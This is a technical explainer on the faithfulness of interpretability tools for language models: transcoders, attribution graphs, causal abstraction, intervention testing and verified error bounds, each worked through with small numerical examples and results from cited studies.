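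A large score also does not explain an attention pattern by itself, because attention depends on how each position's score compares with the others. A pair of features that adds 2 to every position's score leaves the pattern unchanged. To explain why a head attended to "Sally", one may need to know why it attended less to the other words, and the method does not yet automatically identify which of those words are important to the explanation.

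Other groups have approached attention scores without transcoders. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for low-dimensional signals that the model writes into tokens and that heads use to compute where to attend. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits the joint query-key space into a few interpretable parts. It attributes each attention score to these parts and reports the unexplained remainder, which serves roughly the same purpose for attention as an error node does for an MLP.

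In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) revisited a head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions and looked at its behaviour on ordinary text. None of its strongest examples were multiple-choice questions. The head seems to attend more generally to whatever the model has marked as relevant, for instance in a dialogue between two speakers. "This head finds the correct answer" may therefore be a fair description on one prompt but false in general.

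They also found a head that connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". Explanations of individual examples were consistent with a rule covering every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tried each year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. They think no method yet breaks an attention layer into interpretable parts and faithfully reconstructs it, as transcoders do, imperfectly, for MLPs.

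### Frozen normalization

Freezing the denominators removes effects that the model may rely on. Suppose the residual stream is (3, 12), a feature F contributes 8 of the 12, and the denominator is the vector's length, about 12.4. A later feature that reads only the first entry receives 3/12.4, or 0.24. If we remove F, the stream becomes (3, 4) and its length drops to 5, so the later feature receives 3/5, or 0.6, in the underlying model. It still receives 0.24 in the local replacement model, because the denominator stays at 12.4.

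F suppresses the later feature by more than half, but the graph has no edge between them. F contributes nothing to the later feature given this denominator, but removing F would still affect that feature.

Some evidence suggests that models use this effect. Heimersheim and Turner observed that the residual stream grows exponentially in length from layer to layer in several families of language models, and Ameisen and colleagues saw the same in their 18-layer model. Heimersheim and Turner conjecture that the growth makes room for new information. A layer can write something new at a larger scale, which raises the denominator and shrinks the older content without erasing it directly. If they are right, changing the denominator is one way the model reduces the influence of old information, and a graph with frozen denominators can't show it. Ameisen and colleagues also suspect that frozen denominators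 cause the local model to predict the size of perturbation effects inaccurately.

### Error nodes

Error nodes send edges to other nodes but receive none, so Ameisen and colleagues say they "pop out of nowhere". In the underlying model, the missing part of an MLP's output depends on the MLP's input, as the rest of the output does. At $x = 2$, substitutes A and B would need error terms of 2 and 11 respectively, but their local models still add 1 and 8.

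The error was therefore 1 on this prompt, and a researcher who reports only that has omitted its causes. If she treats the error node as an independent source that would have added 1 in any case, she has idealized. Similarly, when a path ends at an error node, she can say that she could not trace it further, but not that the computation began there.

On unusual text, tracing a response back to the prompt can fail almost immediately. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware that would search for passwords, using scrambled spelling and random capital letters. Disguising a request this way is a common jailbreak, an attempt to get around a model's safety training. Haiku refused, and the graph shows refusal-related features active just before the response. But almost all the nodes on the misspelled words are error nodes, so the researchers could not find out what in the request had triggered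 the refusal.

They point out that the CLT had probably seen little text like this in training and so was likely to reconstruct it badly. The local model still reproduces the refusal exactly, but it doesn't usefully explain it, because the error terms carry nearly everything the original model computed about the request.

### Inactive features

The local model freezes attention and denominators and holds error terms constant. Inactive features are omitted only from the graph; they remain in the local model and would activate if their input rose above their thresholds.

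Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku's "can't answer" features are on by default because they receive positive input from features that mark the start of an assistant's reply. Features for familiar names suppress them. Suppose that the default input to a "can't answer" feature is 4, that a feature for a familiar name subtracts 5, and that the threshold is 1. The "can't answer" feature then receives −1 and stays off. Without the familiar name, it would receive 4 and switch on, which might change the answer to an admission of ignorance.

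The graph for the familiar name shows neither the "can't answer" feature nor its suppression. Although no such feature was active, these features were still relevant to the answer, since the model might have declined to answer if nothing had suppressed them.

Researchers can't add every inactive feature, because there are millions of them. The comparison with an invented name revealed the relevant ones here, but a researcher has to think of such a comparison first. Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching instead for inactive features that would switch on if a single active feature were removed.

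The set of active features changes with the prompt, so a feature's role in one graph may not carry over to the next. For example, Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* makes a graph of GPT-2 small on the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a later year. It then checks how each of the most influential features affects the output for about 100 other starting years.

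One feature that seemed to promote later years contributed only when the starting year was between 1706 and 1714. Another promoted large numbers, apparently regardless of the starting year, so it could push the model towards 1762 as the end of a war that began in 1790. Both features promoted later years on the original prompt, but neither does so as a general rule. Goodfire cautions that these measurements cover each feature in isolation, whereas many features act together in the model.

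### Measuring what a graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues value error nodes because they give a more precise idea of how incomplete an explanation is. To turn this into a number, Ameisen and colleagues first calculate how much each node influences the output. They take the absolute value of every edge, so that suppression counts as much as promotion, and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix of edges, the influence of every node on every other is

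$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The first term covers direct edges, the next covers paths of two steps, and so on. The strength of a path is the product of its edges.

The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, weighted by the node's influence on the output. It gives partial credit for influence that starts at error nodes, whereas the replacement score counts only influence that starts at the tokens.

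In the earlier example with a replacement score of 0.4, the output has a weight of 1 and a share of 0.8, and the feature that feeds it has a weight of 0.8 and a share of 0.5. The weighted average of the shares is (0.8 + 0.4) / 1.8, or about 0.67. This average counts the feature as explaining most of the output, even though half of the feature's own input is unexplained.

The replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37 mentioned earlier come from a single prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". Ameisen and colleagues report its completeness scores as well:

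| | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two graphs account for nearly the same share of each node's input, but the CLT graph's replacement score is much higher, probably because per-layer transcoders need longer paths. If every node on a path gets 80% of its input from known sources, a path of two steps retains 64% and a path of four steps retains only 41%.

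These figures come from one example and may not be typical. The researchers also averaged both scores over 260 prompts, but they show the averages only as curves in a plot. They report that switching from per-layer transcoders to CLTs brought the largest improvement, and that adding more features brought large but diminishing returns.

Both scores apply to the full graph, which can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. To make it readable, the researchers keep the most influential nodes, which together account for about 80% of the total influence, and then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. They chose both thresholds by hand and describe them as arbitrary.

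When the researchers score a pruned graph, they count the removed nodes as errors, so the score reflects both what the transcoder missed and what they pruned. The acronym graph has 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70 under the default pruning setting, while stricter pruning cut it to 27 nodes.

The simplified diagrams in published case studies leave out still more, and nobody has scored them. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to because the diagrams deliberately exclude features that are necessary but dull, such as those that only indicate that a prompt is about arithmetic. As a less formal measure of success, Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

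None of these scores measures misrepresentation. Another substitute for $y = 3x$, which always outputs 3, needs no error term at $x = 1$. Its error there is smaller than substitute A's, even though A responds to $x$. The scores also don't measure what is lost by freezing attention, because the reasons for an attention pattern have no node in the graph. If the transcoder had reconstructed every MLP perfectly on the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the graph would have received perfect scores without containing any reason why the model attended to "Sally".

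## Testing a replacement by intervention

A graph can get perfect scores even if the network and the replacement model would respond quite differently to a change. To check for this, researchers have to change something inside the network, make the matching change in the replacement model, and compare the results. The theory of causal abstraction provides a formal standard for such comparisons.

### Intervening and translating

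In this theory, a causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the others. Neural networks and short algorithms are both causal models, and a network's variables include its neurons. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its rule.

Suppose that we have a detailed model $L$ and a simpler model $H$. We also have a translation $\tau$ from states of $L$ to states of $H$, and a translation $\omega$ from interventions on $L$ to interventions on $H$. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, require that every intervention $i$ covered by $\omega$ satisfy, in slightly simplified notation,

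$$\tau(L_i) = H_{\omega(i)}$$

where $L_i$ is the state that $L$ ends up in after the intervention. Intervening on $L$ and translating the outcome must give the same result as translating the intervention and carrying it out on $H$.

Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern published earlier definitions in 2019. As *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) restates them, these definitions also require every state of the simpler model to correspond to some state of the detailed one. In the stricter "constructive" version, each variable of $H$ has its own group of variables in $L$, and the groups do not overlap.

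In the currency example, suppose we match the variables by name and set Copenhagen to 1. The network and the CLT then both give Denmark a value of 1 and krone a value of 2. But resetting Denmark to 0 changes krone only in the network, because the CLT computes krone directly from Copenhagen. The CLT is therefore not a causal abstraction of the network under any translation that matches the variables by name and covers interventions on Denmark.

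### When leaving something out is exact

Geiger and colleagues show that researchers can build any such simplification from three operations: dropping variables, merging variables and merging values.

Dropping a variable links its causes directly to its effects. Without Denmark, the network's rules reduce to "krone is twice Copenhagen". This smaller model gives the right answer for every intervention on Copenhagen, and it can't be wrong about Denmark because it has no variable for it. The CLT reduces to the same rule, so it differs from the network only if Denmark stays in the description. The shared rule is a formal version of the earlier conclusion that information about Copenhagen raises "krone" by some route.

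Merging variables treats several variables as one, as when researchers draw a group of features as a supernode. Merging values ignores differences between some of a variable's values. Geiger and colleagues use the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. Saying that a crimson target made the bird peck suggests that a scarlet one would not have, so "red" describes the cause better even though it is less specific.

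A merge can also remove a distinction that matters. In another of their examples, $X$ is 0 or 1 and $Y$ is always $X + 2$. If we merge the two values of $X$, the simpler model no longer determines whether $Y$ is 2 or 3, so it isn't a causal abstraction of the original.

They combine all three operations on a small network that computes the larger of two positive numbers. Its three neurons have the values

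$$y_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad y_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad y_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$$

and its output is half their sum. For inputs of 5 and 3, the neurons are 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 5. Geiger and colleagues drop $y_3$, so that the output rule uses $x_1 + x_2$ directly. They then merge $y_1$ and $y_2$ into one variable, and merge its values until it records only which input is larger. The result is a simple algorithm that checks which input is larger and puts it out.

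The algorithm gives the right output for every pair of inputs, and Geiger and colleagues call it an abstraction of the network. But it fails if we intervene on the merged variable. For inputs of 9 and 2, the first two neurons are 7 and 0. If we copy these values into the run on 5 and 3, the network outputs (7 + 0 + 8)/2 = 7.5. In the algorithm, the copied value is still "the first input is larger", so the output stays at 5. The network uses the size of the difference, which the merge discarded.

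### More units than the network

The largest CLT for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, or about 590,000 for each layer that it replaces, so a replacement model is not necessarily a coarser description of the network. The large number of units is a problem for the definition.

The toy transcoder near the start had three features for an input with two entries. If the features' offsets are left out, an input of (2, 1) gives activations of 2, 1 and 1, because the third feature computes the difference between the two entries. A researcher can set the third activation to 5 in the transcoder, but no input produces activations of 2, 1 and 5. So if the translation consists of reading off the features, some states of the replacement correspond to no state of the network.

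Features also draw on overlapping sets of neurons, which the constructive version doesn't allow. Geiger and colleagues deal with overlap by first expressing the network's activations in new coordinates, for example by rotating them. A rotation keeps the number of variables the same, so it can't turn a few thousand entries into hundreds of thousands of features.

Researchers can still use the theory of causal abstraction to compare a simplified diagram with the replacement model behind it. Pruning drops variables and grouping merges them, so the diagram might be a causal abstraction of the replacement. Even if it is, the replacement might not respond to interventions as the network does. At most, one can expect the replacement to match the network approximately.

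Geiger and colleagues define a graded version of the condition for such cases. The researcher chooses a measure of distance between two states, a set of interventions with a probability for each, and a way to summarize the distances, such as the average. Their example compares ordinary addition with a model that rounds each number down to a multiple of ten before adding. For 12 + 13, the true sum rounds down to 20, and the model also gives 10 + 10 = 20. For 17 + 15, the true sum rounds down to 30, but the model still gives 20. The average error is 4.5, although each error is either 0 or 10. The average also depends on which numbers the researcher tries, and it would be 0 if they all ended in a digit from 0 to 4.

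A score also means little unless we know how much the hypothesis rules out. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers. They then copied internal values from a run on one sum into a run on another and measured how often the output changed as an algorithm predicted, a score called interchange intervention accuracy. An algorithm with a single internal variable for the complete sum scored perfectly at every layer, even early layers where the network had not yet added anything, because the copied values carried everything the output depended on. A more specific hypothesis, that the network had added the first two numbers but not the third, was only partly accurate in the middle layers. Pîslar and colleagues conclude that how much a hypothesis claims trades off against how faithful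 it is.

### Can any model pass?

The translation can also perform the computation that researchers attribute to the network. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, a translation exists from any network to any algorithm. Roughly, they assume that different inputs produce different activations in the hidden layers, and that those layers can produce every output.

The danger is clearest when the translation works like a lookup table. If every input produces a different pattern of activations, the translation can identify the input from its pattern and work out what the algorithm's variables should be. The translation then performs the algorithm's steps, so the network doesn't have to.

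Sutter and colleagues also showed this with language models whose weights were still random. The task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the right name. A random network has learned nothing about names, but with a sufficiently powerful translation it reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

One reply is to allow only linear translations, for which the proof no longer works. Sutter and colleagues point out that this assumes networks encode information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they don't always. Researchers who make this restriction may therefore miss real variables, but without it almost anything passes the test. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that even some linear translations combine causally unrelated features into something that can be mistaken for the variable a researcher is looking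 for.

The complexity of the translation may be informative. As training progressed, Sutter and colleagues could get a perfect score with simpler translations. This suggests that training brings a network closer to the algorithm, even though the score alone can't show it.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) relates the theorem to an older philosophical argument that almost any physical system can count as carrying out almost any computation. The usual response was to require a match in causes and counterfactuals as well as in states. The theorem strengthens the argument because it meets this requirement. Sun and Toneva (2026) conclude in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that alignment with an algorithm is necessary but not sufficient for an interpretation to be right.

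The objection has less force against a trained transcoder. Its encoder is a linear map followed by a threshold, and training fixes it before anyone intervenes. Training also fits the transcoder to the MLP's outputs, not to the results of interventions, so the translation can't have been tailored to pass the test. But after training, researchers still choose which features to group, which layers to intervene at and how strongly to intervene, and these choices can restore some of the freedom that makes a test too easy.

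### Perturbing the network and its replacement

Even switching off a CLT feature is complicated, because the feature writes to several layers. In the currency example, removing it means subtracting 3 from Denmark at the first layer and 6 from krone at the second. If researchers did both while the network was running, the second MLP would read a Denmark value of 0 and add nothing to krone. Subtracting 6 would then remove the feature's effect on krone a second time, leaving krone at −6.

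To avoid this, Ameisen and colleagues use a method they call constrained patching. They first calculate the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers, using the values from the undisturbed run. They then fix the MLP outputs in that range at these values and let the later MLPs run normally. In the example, the first MLP's contribution becomes 3 − 3 = 0 and the second's 6 − 6 = 0, so krone ends at 0.

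Researchers used patching to test whether influence in an attribution graph predicts effects in the underlying model. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in the graph and measured how much the activations of later features changed relative to their original values. The patched range covered the feature's own layer and the next two. The Spearman correlation between a feature's influence on a later feature and the size of the measured change averaged 0.72.

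A Spearman correlation compares rankings, so it is 1 if the graph puts the effects in the right order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. It doesn't measure whether the predicted sizes are right. If a graph assigned three features influences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and switching them off changed a later feature by 1%, 2% and 90%, the correlation would still be 1. The researchers also ignored the signs of the changes, so the correlation doesn't test whether a feature that supposedly suppresses another really does.

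Within these limits, the results are encouraging. In three example graphs, few features had a large influence but no effect when removed, or little influence but a large effect. A separate test on 20 prompts measured how much the output changed when each feature was switched off. A feature's influence through all paths predicted this change better than its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation did.

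Ameisen and colleagues also compared the whole local replacement model with the underlying model. They applied the same perturbation to both at one token position, then subtracted the unperturbed run from the perturbed one to get the net change at each later layer. The error terms make the two models agree before any perturbation, so only the changes are informative. The researchers perturbed the models along random directions, along the input directions of features, and by changing features in earlier layers. They consider the last method closest to what happens on ordinary text.

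One layer after the disturbance, the changes in the underlying model's residual stream and the replacement's had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. If the underlying model's residual stream changes by (1, 0) and the replacement's changes by (0.8, 0.6), the cosine is 0.8, and the squared length of the difference is 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.4. Both figures are therefore consistent with a predicted change of the right size that points about 37 degrees away from the true one. That is far better than chance, since random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, but the error is still more than 60% as long as the change itself.

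In their more detailed results for the largest CLT, the cosine similarity one layer after the intervention ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8, depending on where they intervened. The models diverged further with every layer. The predicted direction of the change grew gradually less accurate, while the predicted size could become badly wrong. They describe their predictions as reasonably good a few layers after an intervention and much worse many layers after it.

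Larger CLTs were slightly worse at predicting the direction of the network's response to an intervention, and worse at predicting its size. This is surprising because larger CLTs have lower reconstruction errors, and their global replacement models match more of the network's outputs. If the effect is real, adding features makes the replacement better at reproducing the network's behavior on undisturbed text but slightly worse at predicting its response to an intervention.

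Per-layer transcoders did about as well as CLTs on direction. Their squared error was lower one layer after the disturbance, but it then grew slightly faster in the largest ones. These averages don't show the clearer advantage for per-layer transcoders that the currency example might suggest, given that they can't skip steps in the same way as CLTs. There could still be such an advantage in particular circuits.

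In all these comparisons, the team froze attention in both the underlying model and the replacement. In the earlier attention-head example, where the true output fell from 8 to 5, both models would then output 8 and appear to agree. The measured errors therefore exclude the effects of changes in attention, and the true gap between the models could be considerably larger.

### Easy and hard confirmations

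A prediction that comes true is weak evidence if it would have come true anyway. Suppose an attribution graph has a chain of edges from feature A to feature B to feature C to the output. A researcher suppresses A in the underlying model and finds that B's activation falls. Ameisen and colleagues point out that this is nearly certain to happen, so it is only weak evidence for the edge from A to B.

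The experiment removes what A writes but keeps the attention weights and input direction used to calculate the edge in the graph. If A contributes 1.6 to B's input, removing that contribution lowers the input by about 1.6, whatever the original MLPs do. This result is guaranteed when the patched range extends right up to the layer where B reads.

The fall in C is more informative. If the patched range ends before the MLPs between B and C, the original network has to carry the effect to C, and the experiment doesn't force those MLPs to respond to B as the transcoder does. The correlation of 0.72 probably overstates how well the graphs predict such indirect effects, because influence through all paths includes the direct edges.

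The addition experiment on 36 + 59 is a good test of knock-on effects. The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path for the last digit of the sum and another for its approximate size. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6 or for one ending in 9, the later features on the last-digit path weakened too, but the approximate-size features stayed mostly intact. This supports the claim that the paths are separate.

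The exact answers were harder to predict. With the 6 suppressed, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had computed the last digit from 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have given a last digit of 2, from 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91. The first result alone would have looked like strong evidence for a precise mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues advise being skeptical of such numerical patterns.

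Many published tests are coarser than this. They usually perturb a whole group of features and check whether the effects go in the predicted direction. For each group, researchers also try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect on the output. Reporting only the largest effect makes a predicted effect more likely to appear and makes it look stronger than it typically is.

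Choosing the range in advance is a better test, because a prediction about where an effect should peak can fail in more ways than a prediction that there will be an effect somewhere. The graph can help with this choice. In the acronym example, features for "Analytics" act on "DAG" mainly through later features at layer 13 and beyond, so Ameisen and colleagues expected suppressing the "Analytics" features to have its full effect if the patched range ended before layer 13. A longer range would include the later features and prevent them from responding.

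The strength of an intervention raises a similar problem. If a feature has an activation of 2, switching the feature off changes its activation by 2. The researchers often multiply the activation by −1, which changes it by 4. For a feature that promotes acronyms whose second letter is A, they had to multiply by −5 to see a clear effect, which would turn an activation of 2 into −10, a change of 12. When they add a feature that was inactive on a prompt, they often set its activation much higher than normal.

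They suspect that weaker interventions fail because a feature captures only part of the mechanism, so switching it off leaves the rest in place. That would be a reason to use a larger factor, but a large factor can also produce effects that the feature doesn't normally have. For example, if a neuron has an input of 10 and the feature supplies 2 of it, switching the feature off leaves 8, and the neuron stays on. Changing the feature's contribution from 2 to −10 lowers the input to −2 and turns the neuron off. The experiment shows that the network is sensitive to the feature's direction, but not that the feature was keeping the neuron on.

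### Bounds for a whole neighbourhood of inputs

However carefully researchers choose their disturbances, they can try only a limited number. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, use methods from software verification to bound the gap between an MLP and its transcoder over a continuous set of inputs. They require a number $\delta$ such that

$$\|\text{MLP}(h) - \text{TC}(h)\|_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \text{ in the set}$$

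The double bars with the infinity sign stand for the largest difference between the two outputs in any single entry. For sparse autoencoders, the same kind of bound applies to the difference between the input and its reconstruction.

In the earlier example, the network computed $3x$ and its substitute computed $2x$. For $x$ between 0.9 and 1.1, the gap is $x$ itself, so the smallest valid $\delta$ is 1.1. Testing $x = 1.05$ shows only that $\delta$ must be at least 1.05. A verifier calculates limits that hold for the whole interval. If it proves that the gap never exceeds 1.2, the smallest valid $\delta$ must lie between 1.05 and 1.2. Ladner and Althoff similarly search for bad inputs to get a lower limit and use a verifier to prove an upper one.

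Ladner and Althoff found a substantial gap at every layer of GPT-2, for both sparse autoencoders and transcoders. The gap was generally larger for transcoders, which have to imitate a computation instead of copying their input. It also grew in later layers. Ladner and Althoff argue that this growth is not an artefact of an overcautious verifier, because the lower limits on the gap rose as well. They think the replacements at later layers may be too unfaithful for meaningful interpretation. However, $\delta$ is an absolute difference, and GPT-2's residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer, so some of the increase may reflect larger activations.

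The guarantee also applies to only one layer at a time, because verifiers cannot yet handle a whole language model. For each layer, Ladner and Althoff build a set of inputs from the activations that a sentence and its variants produce there, along with every point between them. The set may therefore include points that no sentence produces, and the bound doesn't cover the way errors compound from one layer to the next.

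The same paper tests whether features survive a change of wording. Ladner and Althoff replaced one word with a synonym, replaced all the content words before the token they were studying, or had a language model rephrase the sentence. They then compared the 20 most active features before and after, by dividing the number of shared features by the number of distinct features in both lists. If 15 of the 20 stay the same, the overlap is 15/25, or 0.6. The averages across layers were:

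| Replacement | One synonym | All content words | Full rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, transcoders | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 1B, transcoders | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoders | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoders | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| GPT-2, sparse autoencoders | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

An overlap of 0.31 means only nine or ten of the top 20 features stayed the same. The paper's largest reductions, 73% and 95%, match the worst layer of the GPT-2 sparse autoencoders, and the transcoders were much less affected. All these figures are upper limits, since a more damaging paraphrase may exist.

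A low overlap doesn't show that the replacement is unfaithful, because the network itself may process the new wording differently, in which case a faithful replacement should have different active features. Ladner and Althoff acknowledge this and report that the underlying model changed its next-token prediction on 21% of the paraphrases with a single synonym. Conversely, a useless replacement with the same features active on every input would have a perfect overlap. To attribute a change in features to the replacement, researchers would have to show that the network's own computation had stayed the same, and an unchanged prediction is not enough to show this.

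Ladner and Althoff retrained one GPT-2 sparse autoencoder to reduce its worst-case error, which lowered the proven limit on that error by about 90%. Even then, they could guarantee for only two or three of the top 20 features that the feature would survive every variation in the set. They attribute this mainly to the fragility of GPT-2 itself.

They tested only sparse autoencoders and per-layer transcoders, and left CLTs to future work. CLTs will probably be harder to verify one layer at a time, because each layer's reconstruction depends on features from all the earlier layers.

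## Replacements that compute the same values by a different mechanism

A transcoder can reproduce an MLP's outputs exactly on every training example and still compute them by a different mechanism. Its reconstruction error on those examples is then zero, and so are the error terms of any local replacement model built from it on them. A researcher could not detect the different mechanism from these numbers alone.

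### A transcoder that memorizes an example

Olah's toy model, mentioned earlier, shows how training can produce such a transcoder. The network to be imitated takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, so (0.5, −0.2) becomes (0.5, 0.2). Two ReLU units per entry do this exactly:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

For an entry of −0.2, the first unit gives 0 and the second gives 0.2. The true mechanism is known here and handles each entry separately. Olah used the tanh penalty described earlier to train transcoders on inputs whose entries were either zero or random numbers between −1 and 1. The transcoders learned almost exactly these units.

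He then made one example recur. It has a 1 in each of its first three entries and zeros elsewhere, and he calls it $p$. When $p$ made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that contributes

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

to the output, where $\lambda$ and $b$ are learned numbers. The feature recognizes $p$ and puts out $p$. The features for the first three entries also changed, with their input directions rotating until they no longer activated on $p$.

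A smaller version with invented weights shows the consequences. Suppose inputs have three nonnegative entries, so the network returns its input unchanged. Let $\lambda$ be 1 and $b$ be 2. On $p$ = (1, 1, 1) the dot product is 3, so the memorizing feature has an activation of 1 and outputs (1, 1, 1). The feature for the first entry now has the input direction (1, −0.6, −0.6), and the features for the other two entries have rotated in the same way. On $p$ each of these three features receives −0.2 and stays off.

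| Input | Network's output | Transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1.1, 1, 1) | (1.1, 1, 1) | (1.1, 1.1, 1.1) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.4, 0.4, 0) |

The transcoder gives the correct output for the repeated example and for inputs with a single nonzero entry. If other inputs are rare in training, its errors on them add little to the training loss. The network has no unit that responds to the combination, but an attribution graph for $p$ would contain one active feature and no error, so a researcher might conclude that the network recognizes the combination as a whole.

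Olah finds that this kind of false memorization occurs only when the example is repeated in the transcoder's training data and training includes a sparsity penalty. The penalty favors memorization because the memorizing feature lets the transcoder handle $p$ with one active feature instead of three. When he varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, their product determined whether memorizing features formed.

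Both conditions hold for real transcoders, since ordinary training text repeats licences, quotations and standard phrases. But language models also memorize some of these passages, and in those cases a transcoder feature that memorizes the passage is correct. We can't tell from the feature alone whether the network has a counterpart to it.

The experiment, which Olah presents as preliminary, used a tiny network and an example planted to cause the problem, so it shows only that the problem can occur.

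*Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives a reason for more optimism. In a testbed whose true features are known, the vectors that transcoder features write had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, against 0.465 for sparse autoencoders. The paper attributes this to the training objective, on the grounds that a transcoder cannot learn convenient but unfaithful features if it has to reproduce the MLP's behaviour across the whole range of inputs. That claim is too strong, because Olah's transcoder did learn one. The testbed results also leave room for doubt, because the transcoder's normalized reconstruction error was only 0.01 even though a cosine similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees between its vectors and the true ones.

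### Matching slopes as well as values

In the table, the transcoder agrees with the network at $p$ but not at (1.1, 1, 1). Olah therefore proposes to train transcoders to match the MLP's Jacobian, the matrix of slopes that records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At $p$, the two Jacobians in the small example are

$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

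In the network each output depends only on its own input. In the transcoder each depends equally on all three. The proposed penalty adds up the squared differences between the entries:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2$$

Here six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6. Calculating it in full for a real layer would take an enormous amount of computation. Olah instead picks a random direction $v$ and compares how the two systems' outputs change after a small step along it, which gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant. If each entry of $v$ is randomly 1 or −1, the example has eight possible directions. Two give a squared difference of 12 and six give 4, so the average is 6.

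Adding this penalty removed the memorizing feature from Olah's toy transcoder. The features for the first three entries remained slightly rotated.

However, a transcoder can partly avoid a sparsity penalty that sums activations by learning features with large weights and very negative offsets. For example, ReLU(100$x$ − 99.99) has an activation of only 0.01 at $x$ = 1 but a slope of 100, so it can correct the Jacobian while adding almost nothing to the penalty. Olah reports that the tanh penalty helps significantly because it comes closer to counting active features.

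A perfect match may be the wrong goal. Suppose a network in superposition spreads one feature over ten neurons, each of which also helps to represent other things. When the feature is active, Olah expects the layer to respond strongly in one direction and weakly in nine others. He regards the weak responses as by-products of superposition that a transcoder should not copy. This leaves open how close the match should be, and a researcher who sees a mismatch can't immediately tell whether it matters.

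In a real model, the Jacobians of an MLP and its transcoder can differ greatly. Shabalin and Piotrowski calculated the cosine similarity between them, treating each matrix as one long vector. It was about 0.3 for a middle-to-late layer of Gemma 3 4B, compared with 0.58 for the small example above. Nearly all of that 0.3 came from features that are near-copies of neurons. The remaining features together reached only about 0.05.

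Superposition could explain part of the gap, but it explains the 0.05 less convincingly, because the features that don't copy neurons are the ones that should capture what the network spreads across neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that they compared only slopes and did not test responses to interventions, so agreement might be better or worse for larger changes.

Pairs of transcoders trained on the same layer learned mostly different features, even though they differed only in their random starting weights. With about a million features, only 22,000 in one transcoder had a close match in the other, and these accounted for 13.7% of feature activity. With 32,000 features, 9,800 had a match, and these accounted for 29.6%. The two sets could still be alternative descriptions of the same computation, but a researcher who reads one set as the network's own steps has to explain why another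 training run would have produced different steps.

### Skipping a step

A CLT can compute the network's values by a different mechanism even without the repeated example that Olah's transcoder requires, because its features can write to layers beyond the one they read from. To generalize the currency example, suppose the network's first layer reads $x$ and writes $m = x$, and its second layer reads only $m$ and writes $y = 2m$. A single CLT feature can read $x$ and write both values. At $x = 1$, both systems give $m = 1$ and $y = 2$, but if we set $m$ to 0 between the layers, the network's $y$ falls to 0 while the CLT's stays at 2.

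As before, a graph with a single arrow from $x$ to $y$ implies nothing about this intervention, but the runnable CLT predicts its effect incorrectly. The same feature can therefore be part of an accurate summary of the model and still make a simulation of it inaccurate.

When the cross-layer transcoder of Ameisen and colleagues collapsed a chain of Copenhagen features, it may have both harmlessly merged duplicates and skipped a real step. They think collapsing a chain makes it easier to read but risks making it unfaithful. However, the shorter path looks the same whether it has lost a duplicate or a real step.

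If an earlier layer writes in roughly the same direction as a later one, the network is probably strengthening information that is already there. If it writes in a different direction, which the later layer then reads, it has produced an intermediate result. A more direct test is to hide the earlier layer's output from the later one. If both layers read $x$ and add $x$ to $y$, this changes nothing, so one feature can stand for both. If the earlier layer instead computes $m$ from $x$ and the later layer computes $y$ from $m$, hiding $m$ removes $y$.

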